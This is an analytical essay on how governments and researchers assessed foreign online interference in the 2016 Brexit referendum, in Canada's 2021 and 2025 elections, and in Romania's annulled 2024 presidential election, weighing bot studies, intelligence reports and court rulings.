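The committee started from published studies by researchers outside government, which pointed to the preponderance of pro-Brexit or anti-EU stories on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and to bots and trolls on social media. It wanted to know whether secret intelligence supported these studies, so it asked MI5, the domestic security service, for written evidence. MI5 initially sent six lines of text (Forrest, 2020) and, according to The Conversation, referred the committee to open-source material.

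The committee blamed "extreme caution" among the agencies about any role in democratic processes, especially one as contentious as the referendum. In a passage quoted by Vice, it called this attitude illogical, since the agencies' task would have been to protect the process. That seems right, because an agency can find out who is running a network of false accounts without taking a view on how people should vote.

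No later document made up for the six lines. The committee wrote that it had not received any post-referendum assessment of Russian attempts at interference. Asterisks follow that statement in the published text, as Verdict noted, and mark a passage the government withheld. The committee's best-known sentence, which The London Economic quotes, is that the government "had not seen or sought evidence of successful interference". The words "or sought" matter most, because not having seen evidence means less if the government did not look for it.

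The committee could not do the work itself, because it has no staff who intercept messages or trace accounts. It also made no attempt to measure how successful any Russian efforts had been (Setzer, 2020, *British Government Failed to Investigate Russian Interference, U.K. Report Finds*).

### Whose job it was

Several bodies shared responsibility for defending elections against foreign influence, and none thought it had the lead. The committee called the subject a "hot potato". The agencies suggested that the role belonged to the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending and reports on how polls are run, and to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Both rejected it, according to The Conversation. The department told the committee that it dealt mainly with broad policy on disinformation and did not assess hostile states' campaigns.

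The bodies willing to discuss disinformation therefore could not find out who was behind it, and MI5, which could, feared the political risk. The committee proposed that MI5 lead operations and the Home Office handle policy, arguing that the law already makes MI5 responsible for protecting the country from agents of foreign powers.

Some committee members blamed ministers. According to PoliticsHome, Kevan Jones, a Labour MP, said the committee had found "no evidence" because "no one asked the work to be done", and that it was unfair to blame the agencies. Agencies work to priorities the government sets, so the government's failure to ask explains the lack of an assessment better than MI5's reticence does.

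### "No evidence of successful interference"

The committee asked the government to have the intelligence agencies write an assessment like the American one of January 2017, which took the American agencies two months, and to publish an unclassified summary. It wanted to know whether a hostile state had deliberately tried to influence the vote, successfully or not. It argued that even a finding of minimal interference would reassure the public.

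The government refused the same day, replying that it had "seen no evidence of successful interference in the EU Referendum", that the agencies regularly assessed such threats, and that a retrospective assessment was "not necessary". The foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, "categorically" rejected the charge that the government had actively avoided looking, according to PoliticsHome's *Dominic Raab insists Britain ‘not complacent’ about Russia threat*.

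The government could truthfully say it had seen no evidence of a covert campaign whether or not anyone had searched for one, but the statement is more reassuring after a thorough search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks it equally likely that a foreign state did or did not run a campaign, and that a proper search would uncover it, if there was one, four times in five. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a campaign falls from 50% to about 17%. If nobody searches, and a campaign would come to light by chance only one time in ten, seeing no evidence lowers the probability only to about 47%.

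The word "successful" causes a second problem. The committee had asked whether a foreign state was involved, but the government answered a question about whether interference had worked. A peer later asked what ministers made of the open-source studies on bots and trolls. The reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, repeated that the government had seen no evidence of successful interference and did not mention the studies. The effect of a few thousand posts on 33 million voters is almost impossible to isolate, so a government that waits for evidence of success may never have to report interference.

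### What the bot studies counted

Without an official assessment, the public had to rely on academics and the platforms. Their counts of suspicious accounts range from 49 to more than 13,000, largely because they were counting different things.

In *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (2016), Howard and Kollanyi collected tweets with referendum hashtags in early June 2016 and looked for accounts that posted at rates suggesting automation. In *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News* (2017), Bastos and Mercea looked for accounts that tweeted about the referendum and disappeared from Twitter soon after it. Llewellyn and colleagues (2018), at the University of Edinburgh, searched an archive of Brexit tweets for the Internet Research Agency accounts that Twitter had identified to the US Congress. Twitter ran a similar search for a House of Commons committee.

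| Who counted | Material | What made an account suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and Kollanyi | 1.5 million tweets from 313,832 accounts, 5–12 June 2016 | Very high posting rate | Under 1% of accounts sent almost a third of the tweets |
| Bastos and Mercea | About 10 million tweets from 794,949 accounts | Disappeared after the vote | 13,493 accounts |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Brexit tweets, August 2015 to October 2017 | On Twitter's list of 2,752 Russian accounts | 419 accounts, 3,485 tweets |
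| Twitter | Tweets during the campaign | Already attributed to the Internet Research Agency | 49 accounts, 942 tweets |

The first two studies contain no evidence about Russia. A high posting rate does not prove automation, and accounts disappear because Twitter suspends spammers or because people lose interest and delete them. The vanished accounts that Bastos and Mercea studied also retweeted one another in distinctive patterns, which supports a finding of coordination but does not show who ran the accounts.

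The other two searches do concern a known Russian operator, and they found little. Their counts differ partly because the Edinburgh archive covered two years, while Twitter looked only at the campaign. Many of the tweets came on the day of the vote or later. Both searches were seriously limited because they relied on a list of accounts identified through their activity in American politics. The Edinburgh researchers used it because no equivalent list existed for Britain. An operation that built new accounts for a British audience would not have appeared in either count.

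Facebook's first search had the same flaw. In December 2017 the company said that the Internet Research Agency had spent 97 cents on three advertisements that reached about 200 British users. Damian Collins, who chaired the Commons committee, objected that Facebook had only checked accounts the American investigation had already exposed. The company then looked more widely for coordinated Russian activity and reported in February 2018 that it had found nothing more. The wider search is evidence against a large Russian advertising campaign on Facebook, though only Facebook could see the data.

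Larger numbers still circulate. Snell (2026) writes in *On Russia, Brexit and an inability to talk to the public* that hundreds of thousands of Russian bot accounts posted pro-Brexit messages, and cites a newspaper report from November 2017. The press at the time reported about 150,000 Russian-language accounts. Nobody showed that most of these were automated or that the Russian state ran them.

Only one well-known study tried to estimate how bots affected the vote. The economists Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2018) analysed Twitter activity around the referendum and estimated that bots might have added 1.76 percentage points to the Leave share. The bots they identified could have been run from anywhere, and the estimate rests on the large assumption that the link they found between tweets and voting was causal. Even if the estimate is correct, Leave would still have received 50.1% of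 the vote without the bots.

### A committee that summoned companies

The Commons committee that monitors the digital department had already investigated the subject without access to secret intelligence. It published its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, in February 2019, after hearing 73 witnesses and receiving more than 170 written submissions. Former employees of the political data firm Cambridge Analytica were among those willing to testify. In November 2018, using a power that Parliament seldom exercises, an official of the House compelled an American software executive who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents, which the committee published.

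Those documents revealed a good deal about how Facebook had traded access to its users' data, but nothing about who ran false accounts during the referendum. On Russia, the committee depended on outside research and what Facebook and Twitter chose to tell it. In one study, the communications agency 89up examined 261 widely shared articles from RT and Sputnik and estimated that they had 134 million potential impressions on Twitter, compared with 33 million for content from the Vote Leave website. Potential impressions count the followers of everyone who shares a link, whether or not they see it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many people read the material. Russia also owns both outlets openly, so their articles need no attribution.

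Ministers had told the committee that they had seen no successful foreign use of disinformation. The committee's most useful contribution was to object that nobody can define "successful" in retrospect. It asked for an independent investigation of the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the 2016 referendum and the 2017 general election, but its request achieved no more than the ISC's did seventeen months later.

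### A duty to investigate?

Three MPs, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, then took the government to court. They argued that it had breached the right to free elections under the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to investigate credible allegations of Russian interference and by lacking an adequate framework to guard against it. The High Court in London rejected the case in 2021, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *European court throws out UK case on Russia vote meddling* (2025), and the MPs went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

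In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on 22 July 2025 that Britain had not violated the Convention. The journal article *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR* explains that the court did accept for the first time that disinformation and foreign interference can engage the right to free elections. A state may have to act where there is a real risk that interference will destroy the "very essence" of the right, but this threshold is high, and states have wide latitude in choosing how to respond.

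The judges found shortcomings in Britain's initial response. In its favour, they counted the inquiries by two parliamentary committees, which they considered thorough and independent, and new laws, including a 2023 law that made foreign interference a crime. Crediting the government for the inquiries is generous, because the ISC had complained that nobody had investigated the referendum, and ministers had rejected its request for an investigation.

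The case concerned a state's obligations to its voters. The judges did not decide whether Russia had run accounts or paid for them, and their ruling adds no evidence on that question. De Naeyer (2026), in *The Bradshaw Show*, concludes that the judgment produced no real winners or losers. The court has since refused to refer the case to its Grand Chamber, so the ruling stands.

### New words, and still no assessment

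Official wording changed little at first. On 12 January 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that successive governments had seen no evidence of successful interference in the referendum. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *UK Membership of EU* (2026), also cited a September 2016 Electoral Commission report that found the poll had gone ahead without major problems. That report covered how the vote was run and could not establish who had been posting about it.

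A petition for a public inquiry into Russian influence gathered 115,853 signatures, and MPs debated it in February. Byline Times (2026) reported that Jarvis no longer called an inquiry unnecessary but said one would be premature. The government pointed to a review of foreign money in politics by Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant. It had commissioned the review after Nathan Gill, a former leader of Reform UK in Wales, admitted taking bribes to make pro-Russian statements. One MP said in the debate that money was only one of the Kremlin's methods (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Campaigners wrote in *Russian Interference in British Politics* that Rycroft had carried out "a regulatory review, not an investigation or inquiry".

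In October 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, said on a podcast that he had asked on taking office whether Russia had interfered in the referendum and had received "the clear answer that yes, there was" (Associated Press, *UK prime minister say it is 'clear' Russia interfered in 2016 Brexit*, 2026). Russia has long denied meddling in other countries' votes, according to the same report. Downing Street added that Burnham did not think the result had been affected. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said that Russia had tried to interfere and failed (Self, *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says*, 2026).

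Johnson replied that he had asked the security services the same question when he became foreign secretary in July 2016, and that they had reported "no evidence of any successful interference". He wrote that either they had changed their minds or Burnham was lying. Snell points out that Burnham had referred to attempted interference and Johnson to successful interference, so both accounts can be true. He adds that no state body has ever held an inquiry into the matter, so any answer either man received was informal.

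Burnham's basis for the claim about 2016 became less clear when he spoke to MPs. He told them that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2019 general election and that it was "inconceivable that this was the first time". An official judgement supports the claim about 2019, since the government said in July 2020 that Russian actors had almost certainly sought to interfere by amplifying leaked government documents online. The claim about 2016, as he put it to MPs, is only an inference from later behaviour, though it may well be a good one.

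Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, took questions on the subject after his annual speech on 13 October. *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum* (Black, 2026) reproduces his remarks from the *Independent*. He distinguished "interference attempted" from "outcome swayed" and warned against making Russian trolls "look 10ft tall". He also said that RT and Sputnik had come in strongly around the referendum, and that there had been some interference through trolls and bots. He cited the public record for both points, including the reports of the two parliamentary committees. The ISC had taken its account of the bots from open-source studies and had asked MI5 whether there was anything behind them. McCallum's phrase "before you even get to any secret intelligence" leaves open the possibility that there is.

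## Canada: the Hogue Commission and three campaigns it could not tie to a state

Unlike Britain in 2016, Canada had officials who looked for foreign campaigns during its September 2021 general election, recorded what they found and briefed a panel with the power to warn voters. The judge who led the Hogue Commission later read nearly all of their work. She examined three online campaigns that looked like the work of a foreign state and found no definitive proof that a state was behind any of them. Two ran during the 2021 election, one against the Conservative MP Kenny Chiu and one against his party and its leader, Erin O'Toole. China was the suspect in both. The third, in which India was the suspect, began in September 2023, after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told Parliament of a possible link between Indian government agents and the killing of Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Sikh activist in British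 Columbia.

### What the commissioner could read and what she could print

Early in 2023 Canadian newspapers published stories, apparently based on leaked intelligence, about Chinese interference in the elections of 2019 and 2021. The government first appointed a special rapporteur, who reported in May that foreign governments were trying to influence candidates and voters but that he saw no reason to question either result. Most Canadians still wanted a public inquiry, and he resigned in June. On 7 September the government created an inquiry under Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge of the Quebec Court of Appeal. All four recognised parties in the House of Commons agreed on her appointment and her terms of reference.

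According to *Report Summary* (Hogue, 2025), the commissioner had to assess how foreign interference might have affected the two elections, trace how intelligence about it moved through the government, judge how well the country could detect and counter it, and recommend improvements. She heard more than 150 witnesses over 35 days of public hearings and several weeks of closed ones.

The government gave Hogue the relevant documents without blacking out national security material, though it redacted a few for cabinet secrecy, legal privilege or privacy. About 80% of the documents were classified, so her staff had to negotiate over what the public could see, and they made officials justify each deletion or agree to a summary. The rest went into a classified supplement. Hogue writes that nothing in the supplement contradicts her public findings, but readers cannot check this.

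Canadian law also bars a commission from making a damaging finding about people who have had no chance to respond to it. Hogue therefore did not name people who could not respond because they were not allowed to see the intelligence about them. She could not collect evidence as a spy agency does, either. When some diaspora groups asked for a forensic investigation of Russian activity in 2021, she replied that the commission had neither the mandate nor the expertise.

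Hogue had good reason to be careful with the intelligence she did see. At her request, the government listed the major suspected instances of foreign interference since 2018. One of the seven entries was based on sources that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic spy agency, considered reliable. They reported that a foreign official had coerced an MP into doing something in Parliament. CSIS later found from public records that the MP had never done it, and the government removed the entry. The list covered only time-limited events whose impact the government had intelligence about, and it included none of the three online campaigns.

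### Chinese-language media in September 2021

In April 2021 Chiu had introduced a bill to create a public registry of foreign influence. The bill named no country. Hogue (2025), in *Context and Commission's Mandate*, reports that on 6 September, two weeks before the vote, 105.9 Yes My Radio, an outlet in Markham, near Toronto, published an anonymous Chinese-language blog post. The post claimed that any person or group with ties to China might have to register. Two days later CGCTV, a news site in the same city, ran a slightly revised version that attributed Chiu's "anti-China" stance to his Hong Kong background. On 9 September a Toronto-area newspaper, Today Commercial News, carried an anonymous article that claimed Chiu wanted to suppress the Chinese Canadian community and encouraged readers to share the article. Similar messages circulated on WeChat, a Chinese social media app that many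 Mandarin speakers in Canada use.

Chiu collected screenshots, and CSIS asked him for printed copies of the messages. He heard nothing more from the agency until the autumn of 2023. He told the commission that Chinese Canadian volunteers stopped coming forward and that Chinese-language media ignored his replies. He lost his seat to a Liberal.

The stories about O'Toole started earlier. The Conservatives had put forward a motion that recognised China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, as genocide. At the end of August, WeChat users were discussing a claim that O'Toole would ban the app. On 28 August York BBS, a popular WeChat news account, shared an anonymous post that repeated the claim and called him the "Canadian version of Trump". On 8 September the Hill Times, an Ottawa newspaper, quoted a Canadian analyst who said that the Conservatives almost wanted to break off diplomatic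 relations with China. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published an article that drew on that report. At least eight popular WeChat news accounts in Canada and more than a dozen Chinese state and provincial media outlets then shared the claim that the party would "break ties". Hogue writes that the story seems to have stopped circulating after 12 September, but she also dates the WeChat posts to 10 to 16 September.

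The Global Times and the state news agency Xinhua published under their own names, so their part needs no attribution. It is harder to establish whether anyone in the Chinese state told the outlets in Canada what to print. The evidence was better in Chiu's case, where government intelligence suggested close links between both Markham outlets and the Chinese government or its media, whereas York BBS only "may have" had links to China. The claim about breaking ties also began with a real remark by a Canadian in a Canadian newspaper, so an editor could have picked it up without prompting.

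### Six official judgements

Officials noticed both campaigns while they were happening. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, has a unit called Rapid Response Mechanism Canada that searches public online material for foreign manipulation. The unit had detected both campaigns by 9 September and passed its findings to the Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections Task Force. The task force brings together the foreign ministry, CSIS, the federal police and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications. Over the next three years, officials and then Hogue made several judgements about the campaigns.

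| Date | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Foreign ministry unit | Signs of coordination, possibly organic; no evidence that a state directed it |
| October 2021 | Task force | Could not "conclusively assess" how far a foreign government had orchestrated the efforts |
| December 2021 | Task force | No clear evidence that China directed a campaign; "indicators of potential coordination" between Canadian and Chinese outlets |
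| February 2023 | CSIS briefing note | The evidence suggests that China orchestrated or directed the efforts |
| August 2024 | Investigators for the Commissioner of Canada Elections | Chinese officials gave "impetus and direction"; too little evidence of an offence |
| January 2025 | Hogue | No definitive link proven; "strong indicators" of Chinese involvement |

The October assessment responded to a Conservative complaint about thirteen ridings (constituencies). The task force could not "decisively conclude" that China had covertly tried to influence the outcome "in all of the thirteen". That statement would be true whether officials had found interference in twelve ridings or in none. Hogue called the language unclear.

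In its note for a briefing to the prime minister's office, CSIS gave three reasons for its view. The campaigns had coincided with Conservative gains in the polls, the wording resembled that of Chinese state media, and the Canadian outlets had partnership agreements with Chinese entities. David Vigneault, then head of CSIS, testified that the note did not change the task force's conclusion. The two documents conflict less than they appear to, because CSIS used "almost certainly" only for China's motive, namely a belief that the Conservatives were promoting an anti-China platform. CSIS used only "suggest" when addressing whether China had directed the coverage. Neither phrase is a confidence level, so a reader in the prime minister's office could not tell from them how good the evidence was.

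The investigators who enforce election law went further on the question of direction, but they used the word differently. They found that Chinese diplomats and consular officials had steered the campaign against the Conservatives through public statements, and that community associations, business interests and the media had then carried it. This kind of steering doesn't require orders, because an editor who wants to please Beijing can take a cue from a consul's speech.

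Hogue made the same point, writing that there may have been no direct "tasking" because people who wish to help China often know what to do. This creates a problem for her own definition of foreign interference. It covers acts by a foreign state and by those acting on its behalf, which she defined as acting at its direction. An editor in Markham who correctly guessed what Beijing wanted would fall outside that definition, although readers would have seen the same article if Beijing had directed it.

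Officials also could not obtain the evidence that could have settled the matter. Hogue (2025), in *The Government's Capacity to Detect, Deter and Counter Foreign Interference*, explains that when hackers attack a network, CSE can often obtain technical details and foreign intelligence about the incident. A disinformation campaign may leave no such traces, or the platform may not share them. CSE may not direct its activities at anyone in Canada, including the people who wrote and edited these stories. WeChat was not among the seven companies that had signed Canada's voluntary agreement on election integrity. Officials contacted its owner, Tencent, about a different campaign in 2023 but never learned whether the company had acted.

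That later campaign shows that Canada could attribute WeChat activity to China when it had better evidence. In May 2023 a network of accounts spread false or misleading stories about the background and family of Michael Chong, another Conservative MP. The foreign ministry's unit was highly confident that the network was linked to China and estimated that two to five million WeChat users had seen the material. That September the unit agreed with a foreign counterpart that China's Ministry of Public Security probably controlled a bot network that had left thousands of comments on the pages of more than 40 MPs. Both cases involved networks of accounts, whereas the 2021 material spread mainly through Canadian news outlets with real audiences, and any state role would have been visible only in the outlets' private dealings.

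### The campaign after Nijjar's killing

Gunmen killed Nijjar in Surrey, British Columbia, on 18 June 2023. He had supported Khalistan, the independent state that some Sikhs want to create in northern India. On 18 September Trudeau told the House of Commons that Canadian agencies were pursuing credible allegations of a potential link between the killing and agents of the Indian government.

The foreign ministry's unit then detected a disinformation campaign against Trudeau, the Canadian mission in India, Canada's security agencies, the Sikh diaspora and Nijjar's political beliefs. Some posts called Trudeau and Canadian institutions "enablers of terrorism". Several media outlets aligned with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, amplified the campaign.

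There is less published evidence than in the 2021 cases. Hogue does not give the number of accounts, estimate the audience or explain how the unit decided that the posts belonged together. The unit's own report on the episode has the word "potential" in its title. Support from pro-Modi outlets is weak evidence that a government was involved, since nationalist editors have their own reasons to attack a foreign leader who has just accused India of murder. Hogue concluded that the campaign may have been retaliation by a state, but added that "no definitive link to a foreign state could be proven".

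Those words refer to the disinformation campaign, but several news outlets took them to refer to the killing. They reported that the inquiry had found no definitive link between India and Nijjar's death, which would have embarrassed Canada. The mistake is understandable, because the killing is mentioned immediately before the bracket. But the bracket begins "though again", and the preceding paragraph is about the 2021 campaign against O'Toole's party, where Hogue had also found no definitive link, so she was comparing the two online campaigns.

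Hogue (2025) addresses the killing itself in the second volume of *The Government’s Capacity to Detect, Deter and Counter Foreign Interference*, where she writes that intelligence gathered over the summer of 2023 "revealed the Government of India's involvement in the killing". Officials had at first attributed the death to gangs or other criminals, but changed their assessment after South Asian MPs and others insisted on a connection to India. Police arrested four people in May 2024. That October, Canada expelled six Indian diplomats and consular officials whom it called persons of interest in the case. India has repeatedly denied involvement.

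Intelligence about who ordered a killing is separate from intelligence about who wrote a batch of posts, so a finding on one does not settle the other. The misreading did some damage to the public record because India's defenders could cite the judge as having cleared India, when she had written nearly the opposite.

### Did the campaigns cost the Conservatives seats?

O'Toole estimated that misinformation had cost his party between five and nine seats. He testified that, in the party's modelling, its projected vote in certain ridings began to fall as the false stories spread. He accepted that the Liberals would have won anyway. They took 160 seats to the Conservatives' 119, and moving nine seats from the Liberals to the Conservatives would have made the count 151 to 128.

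A shortfall against the party's own forecast does not show what went wrong in those ridings. Some Chinese Canadian voters may have disliked the party's actual policy on China, which the stories exaggerated but did not invent, and others may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to China. The forecast may also have been too optimistic.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a joint project of McGill University and the University of Toronto, studied the election from outside government. Its researchers monitored social media, collected data on a large scale and followed conversations in online communities. They also monitored the Chinese platforms WeChat and Weibo in Mandarin. To look for an effect on voters, they surveyed people of Chinese descent before and after the election to see whether attitudes had shifted.

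The researchers found that Chinese officials and state media had commented on the election, apparently to turn Chinese Canadians against the Conservatives, and that misleading claims about Chiu had circulated. They found no evidence of a significant effect on the election as a whole. More generally, they concluded that misinformation had a limited impact because it prompted little discussion and Canadians could recognise false stories. But they could not rule out an effect in individual ridings. A before-and-after survey is a sensible way to look for a broad change of mood, but finding a shift of a few hundred votes in one riding would take many respondents from that riding.

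Hogue saw a "reasonable possibility" that the stories had affected the result in Chiu's riding, Steveston–Richmond East, but said she could not reach a firmer conclusion because ballots are secret and people vote as they do for many reasons. She found no basis for the claim that the stories had changed the result in multiple ridings, since they had reached only one community. She thought foreign interference of all kinds had likely changed some votes across the 2019 and 2021 elections, though the impact had probably been slight. Her evidence for this includes classified material and covers much more than the online campaigns.

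### Five officials and a high threshold

Canada set up its election warning system with the United States in mind. In 2016 President Barack Obama knew about Russian interference but feared that a public warning would look like an attempt to help his own party. To avoid this problem, Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, published in July 2019, leaves the decision to warn the public to five senior civil servants: the Clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the civil service; the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser; and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs.

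During a campaign, the task force sends this panel daily reports and briefs it weekly. The panel must tell the public if it agrees, by consensus, that one incident or an accumulation of incidents threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. It considers single ridings as well as the whole country. François Daigle, who sat on the panel in 2021, testified that members looked for an incident that was probable and would have a probable impact. They weighed the credibility of the intelligence along with the incident's reach, source and lifespan, and whether it might correct itself.

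The threshold for an announcement is deliberately high because an announcement could damage confidence in the vote or look partisan, and a foreign state might even provoke one to cause that harm. Romania went much further than an announcement in December 2024, when a court annulled a presidential vote over a TikTok campaign.

The panel made no announcement in 2019. It had received reports of irregularities in a Liberal nomination contest in Toronto and of possible Chinese funding for people suspected of interference, but it judged the purpose of the money too unclear to justify an announcement. It had also discussed the Buffalo Chronicle, a website that ran negative articles about Trudeau. Other media debunked the articles, Facebook removed one after talking to government officials, and the panel decided that the media ecosystem had "cleansed itself".

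The panel used the same reasoning in 2021. Chiu had answered the claims about him on social media, and the story about O'Toole had faded well before election day. The panel also said it could not distinguish the campaign against Chiu from ordinary political debate, in which even falsehoods are protected speech unless a foreign state sponsors or amplifies them. It therefore would not warn voters without knowing who was behind the stories, and the agencies could not find that out in the two weeks available or in the three years that followed.

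Hogue was "not at all convinced" by the idea that the media cleanse themselves, because a story can do its damage before it fades. Chinese-language outlets did not carry Chiu's replies, so they never reached the readers who mattered. Hogue nevertheless found the panel's silence reasonable at the time, given the observatory's findings. That part of her reasoning is weak, because the observatory completed its before-and-after survey only after the election, so the results cannot have informed the panel's decision. The uncertain attribution is a better defence of the panel's silence.

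Hogue's criticism of the lack of any smaller step was better supported. The government had no clear guidelines for when to act short of a full announcement, as it had done with Facebook in 2019. The task force's foreign ministry and CSE members remembered briefing party representatives on the two sets of stories, but none of the representatives remembered hearing about them. No written record could settle the matter, and she found only that officials should have passed the information on.

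### Publishing below the threshold in 2025

Morris Rosenberg, a former deputy minister who reviewed the panel's work in the 2021 election, had recommended that the government study whether to announce interference that fell below the threshold. From June 2023 the task force published a report after each federal by-election, and in the reports that Hogue reviewed, it said it had seen no sign of foreign interference. During her hearings, officials were considering having the task force make public announcements itself, perhaps in technical briefings for journalists.

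They adopted that approach for the general election of 28 April 2025. The task force briefed reporters weekly during the campaign and disclosed operations as it found them. In February, during the Liberal leadership race, it had already disclosed a WeChat campaign against Chrystia Freeland, one of the candidates. More than thirty news accounts took part, and the government estimated that two to three million users saw the material.

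On 7 April the task force described a WeChat operation about Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor as prime minister. It had started with Youli-Youmian, the platform's most popular news account, and peaked on 10 and 25 March. The task force said that intelligence linked the account to the Chinese Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, and estimated that the operation had received between one and three million views. On 21 April it disclosed an operation against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto for whom the Hong Kong police had offered a bounty. Accounts on several platforms had coordinated to spread material about the bounty, and searches for his name in Chinese on platforms based in China returned little else. Engagement was low, but the task force considered the operation serious enough to make public a week before the vote, whereas Chiu had waited two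 years for a briefing.

These statements went further than anything officials had published in 2021. In Carney's case they named an account and a party organ, which answers whether a foreign actor was involved and comes close to naming a sponsor. The public still could not examine the intelligence behind the link. The view counts are also a poor guide to how many Canadian voters saw the posts, because most WeChat users live in China. The panel of five kept its high threshold and made no announcement, while the task force published findings that fell below that threshold.

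## Romania, 2024: an election annulled over a TikTok campaign

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on 6 December 2024, twelve days after an independent candidate who had been far behind in the polls won the first round. In 2021, Canada's panel of officials had said nothing to voters about stories it could not attribute. The Romanian judges did not say who had run the campaign that concerned them either, but they cancelled the vote because their legal reasoning did not require them to know. Much of the debate since then has assumed that the ruling depended on who was responsible.

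### From first place to a cancelled run-off

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who opposed Romania's support for Ukraine, had no party backing but won 22.94% of the vote on 24 November, more than two million ballots. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a pro-European centrist, in a run-off on 8 December.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what happened next. On 28 November President Klaus Iohannis convened the Supreme Council of National Defence, a body of the country's political, military and intelligence leaders. The council announced that state and non-state actors had mounted cyberattacks to influence the election, and that TikTok had given preferential treatment to one candidate, whom the council did not name. The Constitutional Court, which had ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, confirmed the first-round results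 on 2 December. Two days later Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes that the council had discussed.

On 6 December the court took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off, and the judges explicitly cancelled those ballots too.

### What each agency reported

The notes came from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), which works inside the country; the Foreign Intelligence Service (SIE); the Interior Ministry's protection directorate; and the Special Telecommunications Service, which runs the state's secure communications. Only some of what they wrote concerned TikTok.

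| Note | Subject | Whom it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, first note | TikTok accounts, Telegram channels and payments | Georgescu's supporters and a Romanian donor |
| SRI, second note | Attacks on the electoral authority's computers | An attacker with the resources of a state, unnamed |
| Interior Ministry | A paid campaign by TikTok influencers | Nobody by name, but the ministry likened it to a Russian campaign in Ukraine |
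| SIE | Russian hostile activity against Romania in general | Russia |

The SIE named Russia in a general account of the threat, and in its note the SRI described the TikTok campaign without accusing any state of running it. Anyone who read the four together could still easily conclude that Russia had run the campaign. *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), a report by the state news agency Agerpres, put "target of Russian hybrid actions" and the financing of Georgescu's campaign in the same headline.

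### Twenty-five thousand accounts, or seventy-six

Nearly every figure in the affair comes from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), in its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). The SRI wrote that a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts directly associated with Georgescu's campaign became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from 2016 and had shown almost no activity until 11 November 2024, when the entire network became active. The agency did not explain what made an account part of the network or say how many of the 25,000 belonged to ordinary supporters.

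Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article, objects that the 797 accounts are older than TikTok. But TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018 and its users kept their accounts, which weakens the objection. Sellers of fake engagement also keep old, idle accounts in stock. The accounts' sudden activation on a single day is better evidence of coordination than their age, but the SRI published no data showing the activation.

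The SRI also reported that no two accounts shared an internet address or other technical resources. It took this as a sign that the operators had tried to hide the size of the network, since bots usually run on common infrastructure. Taken alone, the finding could equally mean that the accounts belonged to 25,000 different people. But mobile carriers route many customers through the same public address, so 25,000 real phone users would be expected to show some overlap, and a complete absence of it would be odd. This argument for the SRI's reading depends on how the addresses were collected and over what period, which the SRI did not report.

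As others repeated the figure, they changed how they described the accounts. The SRI had not called the 25,000 accounts bots, but the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) listed them as "automated accounts" in slides it put online.

The evidence of coordination on Telegram is much firmer. Posts on @propagatorcg, a channel dating from 15 June 2024, instructed subscribers which videos to share, which hashtags and emoji to add, and how to get round TikTok's checks by screen-recording a clip and altering it so that it would pass as original. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), an open-source investigation by the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, likewise describes Telegram as an unofficial command hub with close links to the campaign. This evidence establishes that a coordinated network was behind at least part of the activity.

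It is unclear how large a part the channel played. It had 1,088 subscribers on the day of the first round, 3,755 by 28 November and 5,005 by 1 December, so most of its audience joined after Georgescu had won the round. If the channel directed all 25,000 accounts, its first-round subscribers must have run about 23 each on average, or the instructions must have reached many people outside the channel.

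TikTok gave the Romanian authorities much smaller figures on 28 November, and the SRI included them in the same note. The company had found 1,183 accounts that used the tag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 157 had registered after the Telegram channel opened, and 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. The rest, according to TikTok, belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had used a particular string of emoji with the candidate's name, in 2,912 comments. Georgescu's official account wrote 23% of those comments, about 670, and the others averaged 27 each.

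The figures of 25,000 accounts and 76 accounts appear a page apart in the same document, but they measure different things. TikTok was looking for two specific patterns and would have missed accounts that promoted Georgescu in other ways. The SRI did not try to reconcile the figures, and only the smaller ones come with an explanation of the method used.

### The donor and the influencers

Georgescu had declared to the electoral authority that he spent nothing on his campaign. The SRI contradicted him, citing Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who used the TikTok account "bogpr" and had worked as a programmer for cryptocurrency firms. It said he had donated more than one million euros on TikTok. TikTok confirmed his identity and said he had paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users who were promoting Georgescu. Much of the press coverage reported the larger figure as the cost of the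 campaign, although the SRI gave no dates for it.

The best evidence in the files comes from a company that had the payment records and confirmed who had paid, when, and how much. It identifies a sponsor for some of the promotion, who lived in Romania. The SRI noted that the sponsor's lifestyle did not match his own company's business, which raises the question of whether the money was his, but it offered no evidence that the money came from abroad.

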